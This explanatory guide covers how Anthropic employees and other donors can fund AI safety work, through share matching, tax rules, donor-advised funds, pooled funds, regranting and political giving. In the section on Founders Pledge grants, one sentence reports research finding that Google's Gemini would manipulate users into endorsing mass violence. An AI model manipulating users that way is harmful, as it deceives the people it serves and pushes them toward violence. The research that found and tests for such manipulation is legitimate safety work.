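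The difference is large for two employees who each hold $4 million in stock and pledge as much as the match covers:

| | Joined by 2024 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Employee gives | $2 million | $1 million |
| Anthropic adds | $6 million | $1 million |
| Charity receives | $8 million | $2 million |
| Employee keeps | $2 million | $3 million |

The earlier hire gives twice as much as the later one, and charity receives four times as much. If a later hire also gave half, charity would receive $3 million, because the second million would not be matched.

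A match adds to a donor's counterfactual impact only if the company would not have given the money anyway. Anthropic's match seems to meet this condition for most causes. Without the employee's pledge, the matching shares would probably have stayed with the company's other shareholders, few of whom would have spent them on AI safety. An employee who joined by 2024 and can direct the match to the charities they support therefore does about four times as much good with each matched dollar as a donor elsewhere does by giving a dollar to the same charities.

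Anthropic pays the match in Class N shares, which carry no vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies file before selling shares to the public, Class N shares have the same economic rights as ordinary Class A shares and generally convert into them when the holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer. A charity should therefore be able to sell them at the market price. Some charities that hold Anthropic shares have also given up their votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two agreements in the filing that irrevocably let Dario Amodei, the chief executive, vote charities' shares.

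### Why donors give shares instead of cash

An American who sells shares for more than they cost pays capital gains tax on the difference. A donor who has owned the shares for more than a year can avoid the tax by giving them to a public charity. The charity pays no tax when it sells them, and the donor can still deduct the shares' full market value from taxable income.

Suppose an employee owns shares worth $1 million that cost her $100,000. If she sells them first, she owes $214,200 in federal tax on her $900,000 gain, at the top rate of 23.8%, and has $785,800 left to donate. If she gives the shares directly, the charity gets the whole $1 million.

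She also gets a larger deduction. Since the start of 2026, a deduction has saved a top earner at most 35 cents per dollar, or $350,000 on this gift. Selling the shares and keeping the money would have left her with $785,800, so the gift costs her about $436,000 after the deduction, ignoring state taxes and some smaller adjustments. With a 3-to-1 match, charity receives $4 million, and she pays about 11 cents for each dollar it receives. With a 1-to-1 match, she pays about 22 cents. A trader in the same tax bracket who donates cash from salary pays about 65 cents.

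A donor can deduct gifts of appreciated shares up to 30% of income each year, and can carry the rest forward for five more years. Someone with a steady income of $1 million could deduct $1.8 million over the six years, so the last $200,000 of a $2 million gift would bring no tax relief. Employees who sell a lot of their own stock after the listing will have much higher incomes that year, which makes it a good year to give.

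Recent hires usually save less tax by donating shares. The tax authorities treat ordinary share awards as wages when they vest, and only later growth counts as a capital gain. An employee whose shares vested last month therefore has very little gain to avoid tax on, while an early employee who bought shares cheaply through options has a very large one. Investors valued Anthropic at $4.1 billion in spring 2023 and $350 billion in early 2026 (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*), and it listed at about $1.5 trillion.

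### How a donor-advised fund works

Few employees will have chosen their charities by the time it makes sense to give. A donor-advised fund lets them give first and choose the charities later. The donor transfers shares to a sponsor, which is a public charity, and the sponsor opens an account in the donor's name. The sponsor legally owns the shares. It usually sells them soon after it is allowed to and invests the proceeds, which grow tax-free. When the donor recommends a charity, the sponsor checks that the charity is eligible and normally pays the grant.

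Someone who gives to a donor-advised fund gets the whole deduction at the start because the law treats the gift as complete once the sponsor has it. For the same reason, the money can stay in the account indefinitely. US law requires private foundations to distribute roughly 5% of their assets each year, but it sets no minimum for donor-advised funds. An employee could put shares into an account in 2027, take the deduction and recommend no grants for twenty years. Some sponsors have rules for inactive accounts, but an occasional small grant is often enough to satisfy them.

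The account only partly protects against value drift, because a donor who loses interest in AI safety can still give the money to an unrelated charity. A group counting on money from an employee's account therefore still depends on that employee's opinion of its work.

Anthropic works with several providers of these accounts, including Daffy. Adam Nash, Daffy's chief executive, told Pollard that he expected people in AI to give sooner than earlier generations of donors because they already see the technology's effects. He may be right, but he has a commercial interest in the accounts, and nobody yet has figures on how quickly Anthropic's staff donate the money in theirs.

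Companies can also use donor-advised funds. In November 2026, Canelakes reports, Anthropic promised $50 million to an account run by the San Francisco Foundation, which will support local charities until the end of 2027. A food bank, a winter shelter and two other recipients shared an initial $500,000, so by 23 November the public could trace about 1% of the pledge to working charities.

### What employees can do before the lockup ends

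Most of the shares are still locked up. In a lockup, insiders agree not to sell or transfer most of their shares for a period after a stock market listing, so that they don't flood the market while the price is settling. Anthropic set its issue price on 18 November 2026, and its shares began trading the next day. Most holders face a lockup of up to 180 days, which would end on 17 May 2027 if it runs from the date of the prospectus. It could end sooner, after the company reports its first-quarter results for 2027.

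The seven founders have a longer lockup of up to 365 days. It ends on 18 November 2027 or some time after the results for the third quarter of that year, whichever comes first. They may be able to sell some of their shares after about 180 days.

Pollard reported that many employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring. If the process moves quickly, an employee might transfer shares in May, the sponsor might sell them within days, and a charity might have the cash in June. Any hesitation over where to give would delay the donation further.

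The donor and the charity also bear the risk that the share price will change while they wait. Suppose an employee has pledged 10,000 shares and qualifies for 30,000 more from Anthropic. At the issue price of $83, the 40,000 shares were worth $3.32 million. They were worth $4.46 million when trading opened at $111.50, and $3.51 million at the close on 23 November, when the price was $87.64. A charity that had budgeted around the opening price would have lost more than a fifth of the expected gift in three trading days, before it or the donor could sell any shares.

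### Three channels and what they are worth

Press reports often combine three different commitments of Anthropic shares. Employees have pledged shares, which the company will match. The company has put some of its own stock into a Public Benefit Fund. The founders have promised most of their personal holdings, which the match does not cover. The dollar value of all three depends on the share price.

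On 19 November TechCrunch estimated that, at roughly $95 a share, the employee pledges, the match and the fund could together be worth about $156 billion. Canelakes reports this estimate and the number of shares in the fund. The founders together hold roughly 1.69 billion shares, according to Sataua (2026) in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, and the founders' row below uses 80% of that number.

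| Value in billions of dollars | At $83, the issue price | At $87.64, the close on 23 November | At $95, TechCrunch's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares pledged by employees | 20 | 21 | 23 |
| Anthropic's match | 46 | 49 | 53 |
| Public Benefit Fund | 70 | 74 | 80 |
| **Total without the founders** | **136** | **144** | **156** |
| Founders' pledge | 112 | 118 | 128 |

Selling the shares quickly would probably raise less than these totals. The four commitments add up to about 3 billion shares, roughly three times as many as Anthropic sold in its record listing, and selling that many could push the price down.

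#### Employee pledges

TechCrunch's employee figures are estimates, but they are consistent with the published terms. A match of $53 billion on $23 billion of pledges averages 2.3 matching shares for each share pledged. If the match covers every pledged share, about two-thirds of the pledged stock must come from people on the 3-to-1 rate. That is plausible, because early employees received their shares when the company was worth far less.

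Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. If half of them made all the pledges, the average pledge is worth nearly $9 million at $95 a share, before any match. By comparison, the average person who has signed the 10% Pledge gives a little over $5,000 a year. A few hundred early Anthropic employees probably account for most of the pledged money, and a recent hire may have pledged very little.

Donated shares in AI companies are the most promising near-term source of funding for AI safety groups. Some of the donors work on safety themselves, and donors should be able to transfer most of their shares by May. It is unclear how many will choose to give to AI safety.

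#### The Public Benefit Fund

The fund is the largest part of TechCrunch's total but has the fewest published details. Anthropic announced it on 18 October in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) and committed 5% of the company's shares to it, subject to stockholder approval. The S-1, filed eight days later, records a contribution of 846.8 million shares.

The board can choose to add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 issue price, which would put the first addition at $124.50 a share. At that price, the original stake would be worth about $105 billion, and the extra 2% would add more than $40 billion.

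Anthropic set up the fund as a wholly owned limited liability company rather than a 501(c)(3), the usual US form for a charity. It wanted the freedom to switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. But the shares still belong to a company Anthropic controls. When an employee moves shares to a donor-advised fund, an independent charity owns them and can use them only for charitable purposes. Outsiders have no comparable assurance about Anthropic's fund until the company publishes the fund's rules.

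In late October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would receive its money. By late November, the company had promised more detail in the coming months but given no timetable for payments. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

AI safety may not get much from Anthropic's public benefit fund. Anthropic said it keeps its AI safety research inside the company because that work also has commercial value, and its main example of what the fund might support was help for workers displaced by AI. Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) similarly lists nonprofits, communities and research into AI's economic impact. The announcement doesn't exclude outside safety groups, but they would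 be unwise to count on the money.

#### The founders' pledge

Amodei announced in a January 2026 essay that he and his six co-founders would give away 80% of their wealth. He presented the pledge as a response to the concentration of wealth that he expects AI to cause, and wrote that rich people "have an obligation to help solve this problem". The S-1 repeats the pledge, but states it as 80% of each founder's personal equity in Anthropic.

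The promised shares have risen in value on paper. In October, Sataua valued them at about $79 billion, using the price from Anthropic's latest private funding round. Less than a month later, they were worth $112 billion at the issue price.

The filing also calls the founders' public pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and states that they are not legally binding. The founders have not fixed the timing, amounts or recipients, and they could use charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other vehicles.

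This wording is weak evidence of what the founders intend. Companies can face lawsuits for misleading investors in a filing, so Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to describe a moral promise cautiously. A founder who wanted to remove the doubt could transfer shares irrevocably once the lockup allows it.

Anthropic's founders would lose little of their power by giving their shares away. A company that they jointly own holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A founder can give away up to 98% of the Class A shares they held at the listing and still help decide how to cast those votes. (A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint a majority of the board.) Founders often delay giving because they fear losing control, and Anthropic's have largely removed that reason.

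Anthropic has said that the earlier pledges and the fund together commit roughly 20% of its shares to public benefit. The published estimates add up to about 18%. The fund holds 5% of the shares that existed before the listing, the founders' pledge is about 8%, and the employee pledges and match are nearly 5%. TechCrunch may have underestimated the employee pledges, or Anthropic may have rounded up or counted gifts that the estimates omit.

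### What the match costs other shareholders

Anthropic's match comes at the expense of its other shareholders, because when a company issues new shares and gives them away, it spends no cash but everyone else owns a smaller part of the business. *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (Weinberg, The Information, October 2026) reported that the figures Anthropic had shown prospective investors included a non-cash expense for this giving.

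Based on TechCrunch's estimates, a match of $53 billion at $95 a share is about 560 million shares, or roughly 3% of the company. If Anthropic issues them all as new shares, an investor with a $1 million stake gives up about $30,000 to charities that other people have chosen. Once the fund had given away its whole stake, it would have cost the same investor about $50,000 more.

Investors who bought at the listing could read about these commitments beforehand, and presumably paid slightly less because of them. Some may also think the match helps Anthropic recruit and keep staff who care about giving. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This gives the board more room to defend such generosity than an ordinary company's board would have. The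 lower rate for later hires limits the cost, which would otherwise have grown quickly as the company hired thousands of people.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The main charitable stake in OpenAI belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which owned about 26% of the company in June 2026, according to AI Coachella Valley (2026). AI Coachella Valley put the stake at roughly $220 billion, based on a funding round in March. That is close to the combined value of all Anthropic's commitments at Anthropic's issue price. But the foundation's leaders decide how to spend the money, and the stake doesn't grow when an employee donates, so it doesn't multiply the gifts of OpenAI employees who are earning to give.

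Google DeepMind employees receive stock in its parent company, Alphabet, which has traded publicly for more than twenty years, so they don't have to wait for a listing before they give. Those who pay US tax get the same tax relief, but many work in London under different rules. Without a match like Anthropic's, $2 million of donated stock provides $2 million for charity, a quarter of what the same gift from an early Anthropic employee would provide.

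## Giving through funds, regranters and advisers

Donors, whether they give from a salary or from Anthropic shares, can choose the recipients themselves or let someone else choose. Pooled funds and regranters decide for the donor, while advisers find and assess projects but leave the final decision to the donor.

### When to delegate

Personal research is worth doing if it is likely to improve the gift by more than the research costs:

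*r × G > h × w*

- G is the size of the gift.
- r is how much more good a dollar would do at the recipient the donor finds than at the best available fund (0.1 means 10% more).
- h is the number of hours the research takes.
- w is what the donor could earn in an hour and give to the fund instead.

In a hypothetical example, two donors would each need 50 hours to compare AI safety projects properly. Each could instead spend that time earning $60 an hour to donate, so doing the research would mean donating $3,000 less.

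| | Donor with $10,000 | Donor with $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement needed to break even | 30% | 0.3% |
| Net result if the donor's choice is 10% better than the fund's | −$2,000 | +$97,000 |
| Net result if the donor's choice is 10% worse than the fund's | −$4,000 | −$103,000 |

The smaller donor should delegate unless she expects her own grants to do almost a third more good than the fund's. The exception is a project she already knows well, perhaps from working with the people who run it, because researching it takes little work.

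The donor with $1 million can justify much more research and could even pay someone to do it. But if grantmakers know things she can't find out, 50 hours of work may still lead her to a worse choice than theirs, and far more money is at stake. She might do better to spend those hours choosing between grantmakers.

EA Funds, which runs several pooled funds, argues that most individual donors would achieve more by giving through a fund. Its grantmakers receive applications from projects that few outsiders have heard of. A donor working alone mostly hears about organisations with communications staff, which tend to need more money least. Grantmakers can also compare thousands of applications, find out what other funders plan to support, and process each payment cheaply. EA Funds was asking for donations when it made this argument, but it conceded that some well-connected donors may find better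 projects than a fund would.

Some employees of AI companies may be in that position, at least for technical work. The Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar told Transformer that he would be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic's staff using their money to improve their own industry, because they are the experts on it. But they may know very little about lobbying in Brussels or running a charity, so it can make sense for them to choose some recipients themselves and delegate the other choices.

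### Funds open to small donors

From 2023, Giving What We Can relied on two public funds, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund, when it advised donors on reducing catastrophic risks. Both funds are now closing.

The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million. The average grant was about $42,000, and many new projects got their first money from the fund. Its managers mostly did research, worked in policy or ran organisations, and made grants part-time, because the fund wanted the judgment of people who did the kind of work it paid for.

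Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors, opened the Emerging Challenges Fund in August 2022. According to Longview's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, the fund was meant to let anyone support effective, "legible" work on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Work is legible if its value is easy to explain. This condition is sensible for a fund with thousands of donors who will never meet the grantmakers, but it counts against confidential policy work and strange research ideas, however good they are.

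Longview Philanthropy's public Emerging Challenges Fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, an average of about $690 each, and made six grants. Longview directed more than $50 million in total that year. It closed the fund because running it well took a lot of time and attention, and because Longview considers itself better suited to advising major donors.

The Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing lead gave different reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The managers had other work that seemed more valuable. Some of the grants they were most excited about, such as those to individuals, companies and groups close to politics, had also created legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. Over time the lead had started to take into account what the Centre could handle when deciding which grants to consider.

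The lead thought the fund's record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement" and so closed the fund instead of passing its name to a new team. This was honest, but it also shows that donors can't rely much on a fund's name. A donor with a standing monthly gift was relying on a handful of part-time managers, who could all leave at once.

About a quarter of the remaining money, roughly $0.9 million, goes to the new Transformative AI Fund at EA Funds. The old managers will direct most of the rest. The new fund's full-time head, Lowe Lundin, used to lead AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. The fund was hiring a second grantmaker when it launched. It mainly funds early-stage work on technical safety and governance. It expects to make most grants below $150,000 and few above $300,000, leaving larger funders to support established organisations.

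The Transformative AI Fund accepts gifts of any size. EA Funds warns donors that most of its grants will achieve little or nothing and that it is counting on a few large successes. It promised a first quarterly report by the end of 2026, in which some confidential grants will appear only in the totals.

Small donors can also give to the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund at Founders Pledge, whose own researchers choose the grants. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth about $1.2 million, including $200,000 from the Founders Pledge community rather than the fund. The largest, $500,000, went to FAR.AI, a research group that had found Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence. The money pays for tests of manipulation for the EU's AI Office. Founders Pledge published its reasons for all five grants, so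 donors can at least check whether they seem sensible.

Giving What We Can has not yet evaluated either fund. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) explains that the charity's assessment of the Long-Term Future Fund doesn't apply to a new team. The charity approached eight grantmakers in 2026, but only one, which specialises in nuclear weapons, was available and ready for an evaluation.

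Giving What We Can still recommends its own Risks and Resilience Fund, which passes money to grantmakers it trusts. But Giving What We Can will hold some or all of the money that arrives from October 2026 until it finishes more evaluations in early 2027. A donor who thinks AI safety groups need money now may reasonably prefer an unevaluated fund that is already making grants.

### Private funds and advisers for large donors

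Donors with more than $100,000 to give have better-staffed options. Longview offers them its private Frontier AI Fund, which pays for research, training, communications and advocacy. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, the fund raised $20 million in its first nine months, from December 2024 to September 2025, and paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations. The Emerging Challenges Fund granted about a third of that in four years.

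Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes how its staff investigate grants. They start from a long list of projects and ask what each grant would change, how competent the key people are, what would happen without the money, and why the project might fail. They recommend a grant only if at least two of them think it is exceptional. Longview gives the donor a written report that includes the best case against the grant and numerical predictions of its effects, and later checks what the project achieved.

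Those predictions should let a donor judge Longview's staff after a few years. Outsiders can't do the same, because the private funds' reports go directly to donors. Longview says privacy lets it support riskier or confidential projects. A group lobbying for AI rules, for example, has good reason to hide its plans from opponents. But someone considering a first gift has to take much of the fund's quality on trust.

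Longview also helps major donors plan their giving, meet its grantmakers and carry out legal checks. This suits an Anthropic employee who has put shares into a donor-advised fund and wants to approve each grant without having to find the projects. Transformer names the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project as offering similar services.

Coefficient Giving seeks outside donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. They can join its funds for particular causes, including AI safety, and so use the research of a much larger staff. Its record with such donors is mainly in global health and wellbeing, for which it told Transformer it had raised more than $300 million from them in the last few years. Joining its AI safety fund makes sense for someone who shares its priorities, but does little for the groups it has decided not to support.

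### Regranting at Manifund

Manifund, an online funding platform, gives budgets to individual experts who can approve grants without a committee. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 people, totaling $5.1 million. In the latest cycle, from spring 2025 to June 2026, they made 146 grants totaling $2.0 million, an average of about $14,000. The grants ranged from $50 to $200,000.

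Regranting can fund projects that a cautious committee would probably reject. Gavin Leech gave $97,000 towards a feature film about people gradually losing power to AI, and only one other regranter contributed, giving $3,000. Joel Becker alone provided $150,000 for Lyptus Research, a new safety group in Sydney. The drawback is that nobody else has to agree before a regranter makes a bad grant, though Manifund can give that regranter less money next time.

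Manifund publishes the grants and often the regranter's reasons, which makes conflicts of interest easier to see. One regranter gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the website LessWrong, and disclosed that her employer was working with Lightcone on new projects.

Regranters have separate budgets but don't always choose independently. The largest recipient in the latest cycle was Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. It received $365,000 from five regranters. One of them, Neel Nanda, had asked the group to apply and gave it $200,000, and the other four gave in the same month. They may each have concluded that Forethought was excellent, or some may have followed Nanda's lead.

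### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund combines several opinions

The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to create Skype. It asks several people, called recommenders, to evaluate applications, and uses software to combine their opinions without a majority vote. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) calls this the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". It works as follows:

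1. An applicant normally needs a Speculation Grant, an early payment that one of a group of trusted people can approve, to be sure of entering the round.
2. Each recommender estimates how much good successive amounts of money would do at each organisation. The first $100,000 might be very valuable and the third almost useless.
3. The software lets the recommenders take turns. On each turn, some money goes to whichever organisation that recommender values most at the margin.
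4. The recommenders vote on which topics to discuss, argue about them, and revise their estimates until the last meeting.
5. The funder rates the recommenders in a similar way, by how much he values each further dollar given on their advice. He can then adjust the final grants.

Suppose a funder has $400,000 and trusts two recommenders, Ann and Ben, equally. They give these invented values to the first, second and third $100,000 at three organisations:

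| | Research lab | Think tank | Training course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10, 7, 2 | 5, 3, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Ben | 3, 1, 0 | 4, 2, 1 | 9, 7, 3 |
| Average | 6.5, 4, 1 | 4.5, 2.5, 1 | 5, 3.5, 1.5 |

Ann gives her first $100,000 to the lab and Ben gives his to the course. On their next turns, each still prefers to give another $100,000 to the same recipient. The lab and the course therefore get $200,000 each, and the think tank, which both recommenders quite like, gets nothing. If the funder had followed the average instead, the lab would have received $200,000 and the other two $100,000 each.

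The Survival and Flourishing Fund intends this result, because it would rather support projects that at least one recommender is excited about than those that everyone finds acceptable. This allows it to fund unusual ideas that a cautious committee might reject, but it also allows one overenthusiastic recommender to send a lot of money to a bad project. Other recommenders can publicly disown a grant but can't veto it.

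In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added a simulated recommender that uses the average of everyone's estimates. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows that this made a difference to some groups. For example, the simulated recommender accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR.AI, which is a sign of broad support.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $1,607,000. Of that, $1,561,000 was due to three recommenders in a group focused on freedom, and none came from the simulated average.

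The funder's trust matters as much as the recommenders' opinions. The fund had expected to distribute $2–4 million on the advice of those three people but distributed about $14 million, nearly as much as the six recommenders in the main group directed. The whole round came to $34.3 million, and the fund planned to distribute $20–40 million in 2026.

Other donors can use this work without joining the process. About $9.7 million of the 2025 money was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other people give too. A donor who finds an unfilled 1-to-1 pledge can double a gift, provided nobody else would have filled it. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) also lists grants that the fund's recommenders would make with more money.

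The Survival and Flourishing Fund says a round takes six to eight months, although most organisations receive a Speculation Grant within a month of its approval. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, after his fourth time as a recommender, that the process was under a lot of strain. Recommenders were supposed to spend 30 hours on more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes on each, and he spent longer but still felt short of time.

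Mowshowitz hopes that Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses the same method, will work better because its evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise. The platform plans a round every three months and is open to anyone giving away at least $100,000 in the year. Funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. The platform charges 3% and the evaluators receive 2%, so a donor who gives $1 million pays $50,000 in fees. Mowshowitz is one of the evaluators and has a financial interest in the platform's success.

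### Donor lotteries

A donor lottery gives small donors a chance to direct a large sum. Suppose ten people each put $10,000 into a pot held by a charity. The organiser draws one of them at random, and the winner decides where the whole $100,000 goes. Each person's chance of winning is proportional to their gift, so each of the ten has a 10% chance of directing $100,000. On average, each directs $10,000, the same amount as if they had given alone.

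The lottery saves effort because only the winner has to do the research. If all ten donors spent 50 hours on it at $60 an hour, the research would cost $30,000. In the lottery it costs $3,000, and the winner needs to beat the fund by only 3% to justify the effort, compared with 30% for someone giving $10,000 alone. A winner who doesn't want to do the research can still give the pot to a fund.

The donors don't have to agree about causes, because each has a fair chance of deciding where the money goes. But for nine out of ten, somebody else will decide, and may choose work they think useless. A lottery suits donors who care about the average result and can accept that risk. It makes less sense for someone who already knows of a good project that needs exactly $10,000.

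### Shared views among grantmakers

Dividing a gift between several funds provides less variety than it seems to, because the same people are often involved in more than one. The Long-Term Future Fund's former lead advises the Transformative AI Fund. Oliver Habryka, who helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund, started Lightcone Commons, whose expected funders include Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. A commenter on the Long-Term Future Fund's closure expected many grants to go to the grantmakers' friends and former colleagues, and thought this inevitable in such a small field.

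These connections have some value, since a grantmaker who has worked with an applicant knows things that an application form doesn't show. But they may also lead everyone to overlook the same good projects. Mowshowitz fears that new donors will rely on cautious regranting organisations that "make correlated mistakes" and miss small or strange opportunities. A donor who wants variety should look for grantmakers with different backgrounds and opinions, not just different employers. Charitable funds can't make some gifts, such as those to political candidates.

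### Whether funds choose better than individuals

EA Funds supports its claim that most people should give through a fund with arguments about access and expertise, not a comparison of results. Giving What We Can's evaluations provide another kind of evidence. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, reviewed Longview's public statements and some private documents, including the reasoning behind a selection of grants, before Giving What We Can recommended the Emerging Challenges Fund. Such a review can reveal careless reasoning, but it can't show that the fund's grants did more good than a well-informed individual's would have.

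Results would be hard to compare directly, because a few grants probably account for most of the good. Suppose one grant in a hundred is a great success. A fund that makes 820 grants should expect about eight great successes. An individual with equally good judgment who makes only ten grants has a 90% chance of having none, and so would usually look much worse than the fund.

The case for delegating is strongest for small donors, who save time even if the fund chooses no better than they would. Large donors have more reason to test a grantmaker first, for example by reading its explanations of past grants in a field they know well.

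## Giving directly to organisations and political campaigns

Giving directly makes most sense for donors who already know a project well or want to support work that funds avoid. Someone who helped run a local reading course knows whether another $5,000 would improve it, while a grantmaker could spend almost that much on staff time to find out.

Individuals can also decide quickly, though this advantage has shrunk. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a $10 million grant to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute. Staff approved it 12 days after first speaking with him. An unknown applicant who needs $20,000 can't expect the same attention, because Coefficient Giving is short of staff time and expects to keep refusing good proposals.

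A donor's identity can matter in policy work. A conservative think tank benefits from visibly conservative funders, and a group that works on European law benefits from European ones, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). A programmer in Paris can therefore offer such a group European funding, which an American foundation can't. Individuals can also fund lobbying and election campaigns, which US law makes difficult or impossible for foundations.

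### Questions to ask before giving

A donor should find out what the organisation would do with more money. Comparing its plans with and without an extra $50,000 might show this, but its total budget doesn't. The gift can probably wait if it would only extend the organisation's reserves from 14 months to 15, but it would make a difference at once if it paid for a researcher who has already accepted a conditional offer.

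It also helps to ask which other funders are considering the project and when they will decide. If one has refused, the project may be weaker than it looks, but another donation may also achieve more. Someone raising money for an organisation made both points in the comments on *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, telling readers to update in these two ways because the organisation had received only an early grant through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The funder's reason for refusing helps to show which effect is larger. A refusal is strong evidence about quality if the funder assessed the plan and doubted it, but almost no evidence if the funder had no time to assess it.

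Relying on a single funder is also risky. A group that gets $800,000 of its $1 million budget from one foundation may have to close if the foundation changes its priorities. An additional gift of $50,000 only reduces the foundation's share from 80% to 76%, so the group needs several new donors to become much safer.

### How a gift can release a larger funder's money

What other funders do can affect the value of a gift more than the organisation's quality does. In a hypothetical example, a donor gives $100,000 to a policy group that a large foundation also supports. Each extra $100,000 produces 10 units of good at the policy group and 6 at the foundation's next-best project.

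| How the foundation responds | Policy group's budget | Foundation's spending elsewhere | Good the gift adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts its own grant by $100,000 | No change | +$100,000 | 6 |
| Leaves its grant alone | +$100,000 | No change | 10 |
| Adds $100,000, because it had limited itself to half the budget | +$200,000 | −$100,000 | 20 − 6 = 14 |

If the foundation cuts its grant, the donor has in effect paid for the foundation's next project. A donor who thinks the foundation is equally likely to cut its grant or leave it unchanged should expect the donation to produce 8 units. An organisation that produces 9 units and that no large funder will support would then be a better choice than the policy group.

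In the last row, the foundation does give the policy group an extra $100,000, but it takes that money from another project. If that project were as good as the policy group, the gift would add 20 − 10 = 10 units, the same as with no match.

Coefficient Giving says that many of its strongest grantees want Good Ventures to provide only a minority of their funding, so a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. It has also occasionally offered formal 1-to-1 matches. But a gift that merely replaces Good Ventures' money may now achieve even less than the table suggests. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work, so the money a donor frees may sit unused until someone has time to assess another project.

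### Coefficient Giving's estimate of 2 to 5 times

In October 2025 Coefficient Giving wrote that it could typically point outside donors to opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. It explained that Good Ventures chooses not to support some excellent projects, that policy groups need a wider range of funders, and that independent donors can correct Coefficient Giving's mistakes. For example, it admitted that it had been slow to recognise the growing value of technical safety research, and said it was glad that a smaller fund had paid for some in the meantime.

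Its last reason is that AI safety receives too little money overall, about a twentieth of what philanthropists spend on climate change. That may be true, but it makes Good Ventures' next dollar more valuable too, so it can't explain why an outsider's dollar would do more than one from Good Ventures.

Coefficient Giving published no calculation and no list of the opportunities it had in mind. It also wants more donors to use its advice. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, over twice as much as in 2024. But few advisers would invent the claim that their main client's next dollar does at most half as much good as a new donor's. Benjamin Todd's January 2025 estimate of 1.5 to 3 times, for groups outside Good Ventures' scope, also overlaps with the lower part of the range.

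Both estimates are old, and nobody has published a newer one. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It has probably filled some of the gaps it once left to others. But the last dollar of a much larger budget probably does less good, which would make outside opportunities look better by comparison.

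The estimate covers opportunities that Coefficient Giving's staff pick out for large donors, so it provides little evidence about a $2,000 gift to a famous research group that Good Ventures already supports. A factor of two is believable for a group with a clear reason to need other donors, but a factor of five would need evidence about that particular group.

### Charities, advocacy groups and campaigns

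A donor who wants to influence AI governance has to choose a legal form as well as an organisation. The Congressional Research Service report *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025) explains the rules for nonprofits. The Federal Election Commission's *Contribution limits* lists the limits on political gifts. A political action committee, or PAC, raises money to influence elections. A super PAC can accept gifts of any size but can't give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

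| Recipient | Tax deduction | Most one person can give | What the recipient can do | Donors' names public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) public charity | Yes | No limit | Some lobbying, no election campaigning | No |
| 501(c)(4) group | Generally no | No limit | Unlimited lobbying for its purpose, and some campaigning | Generally no |
| Candidate for Congress | No | $3,500 per election | Run the campaign | Yes, above $200 |
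| Ordinary PAC | No | $5,000 a year | Give to candidates | Yes, above $200 |
| Super PAC | No | No limit | Buy its own advertising | Yes, above $200 |

Charities can publish nonpartisan research and testify when a legislature asks them to. A public charity that opts for a fixed spending test can also spend 20% of its first $500,000 on lobbying, and a falling share of the rest, up to $1 million a year. A charity with a budget of $2 million can therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying. Private foundations face much stricter rules, including a 20% tax on any money they spend on lobbying.

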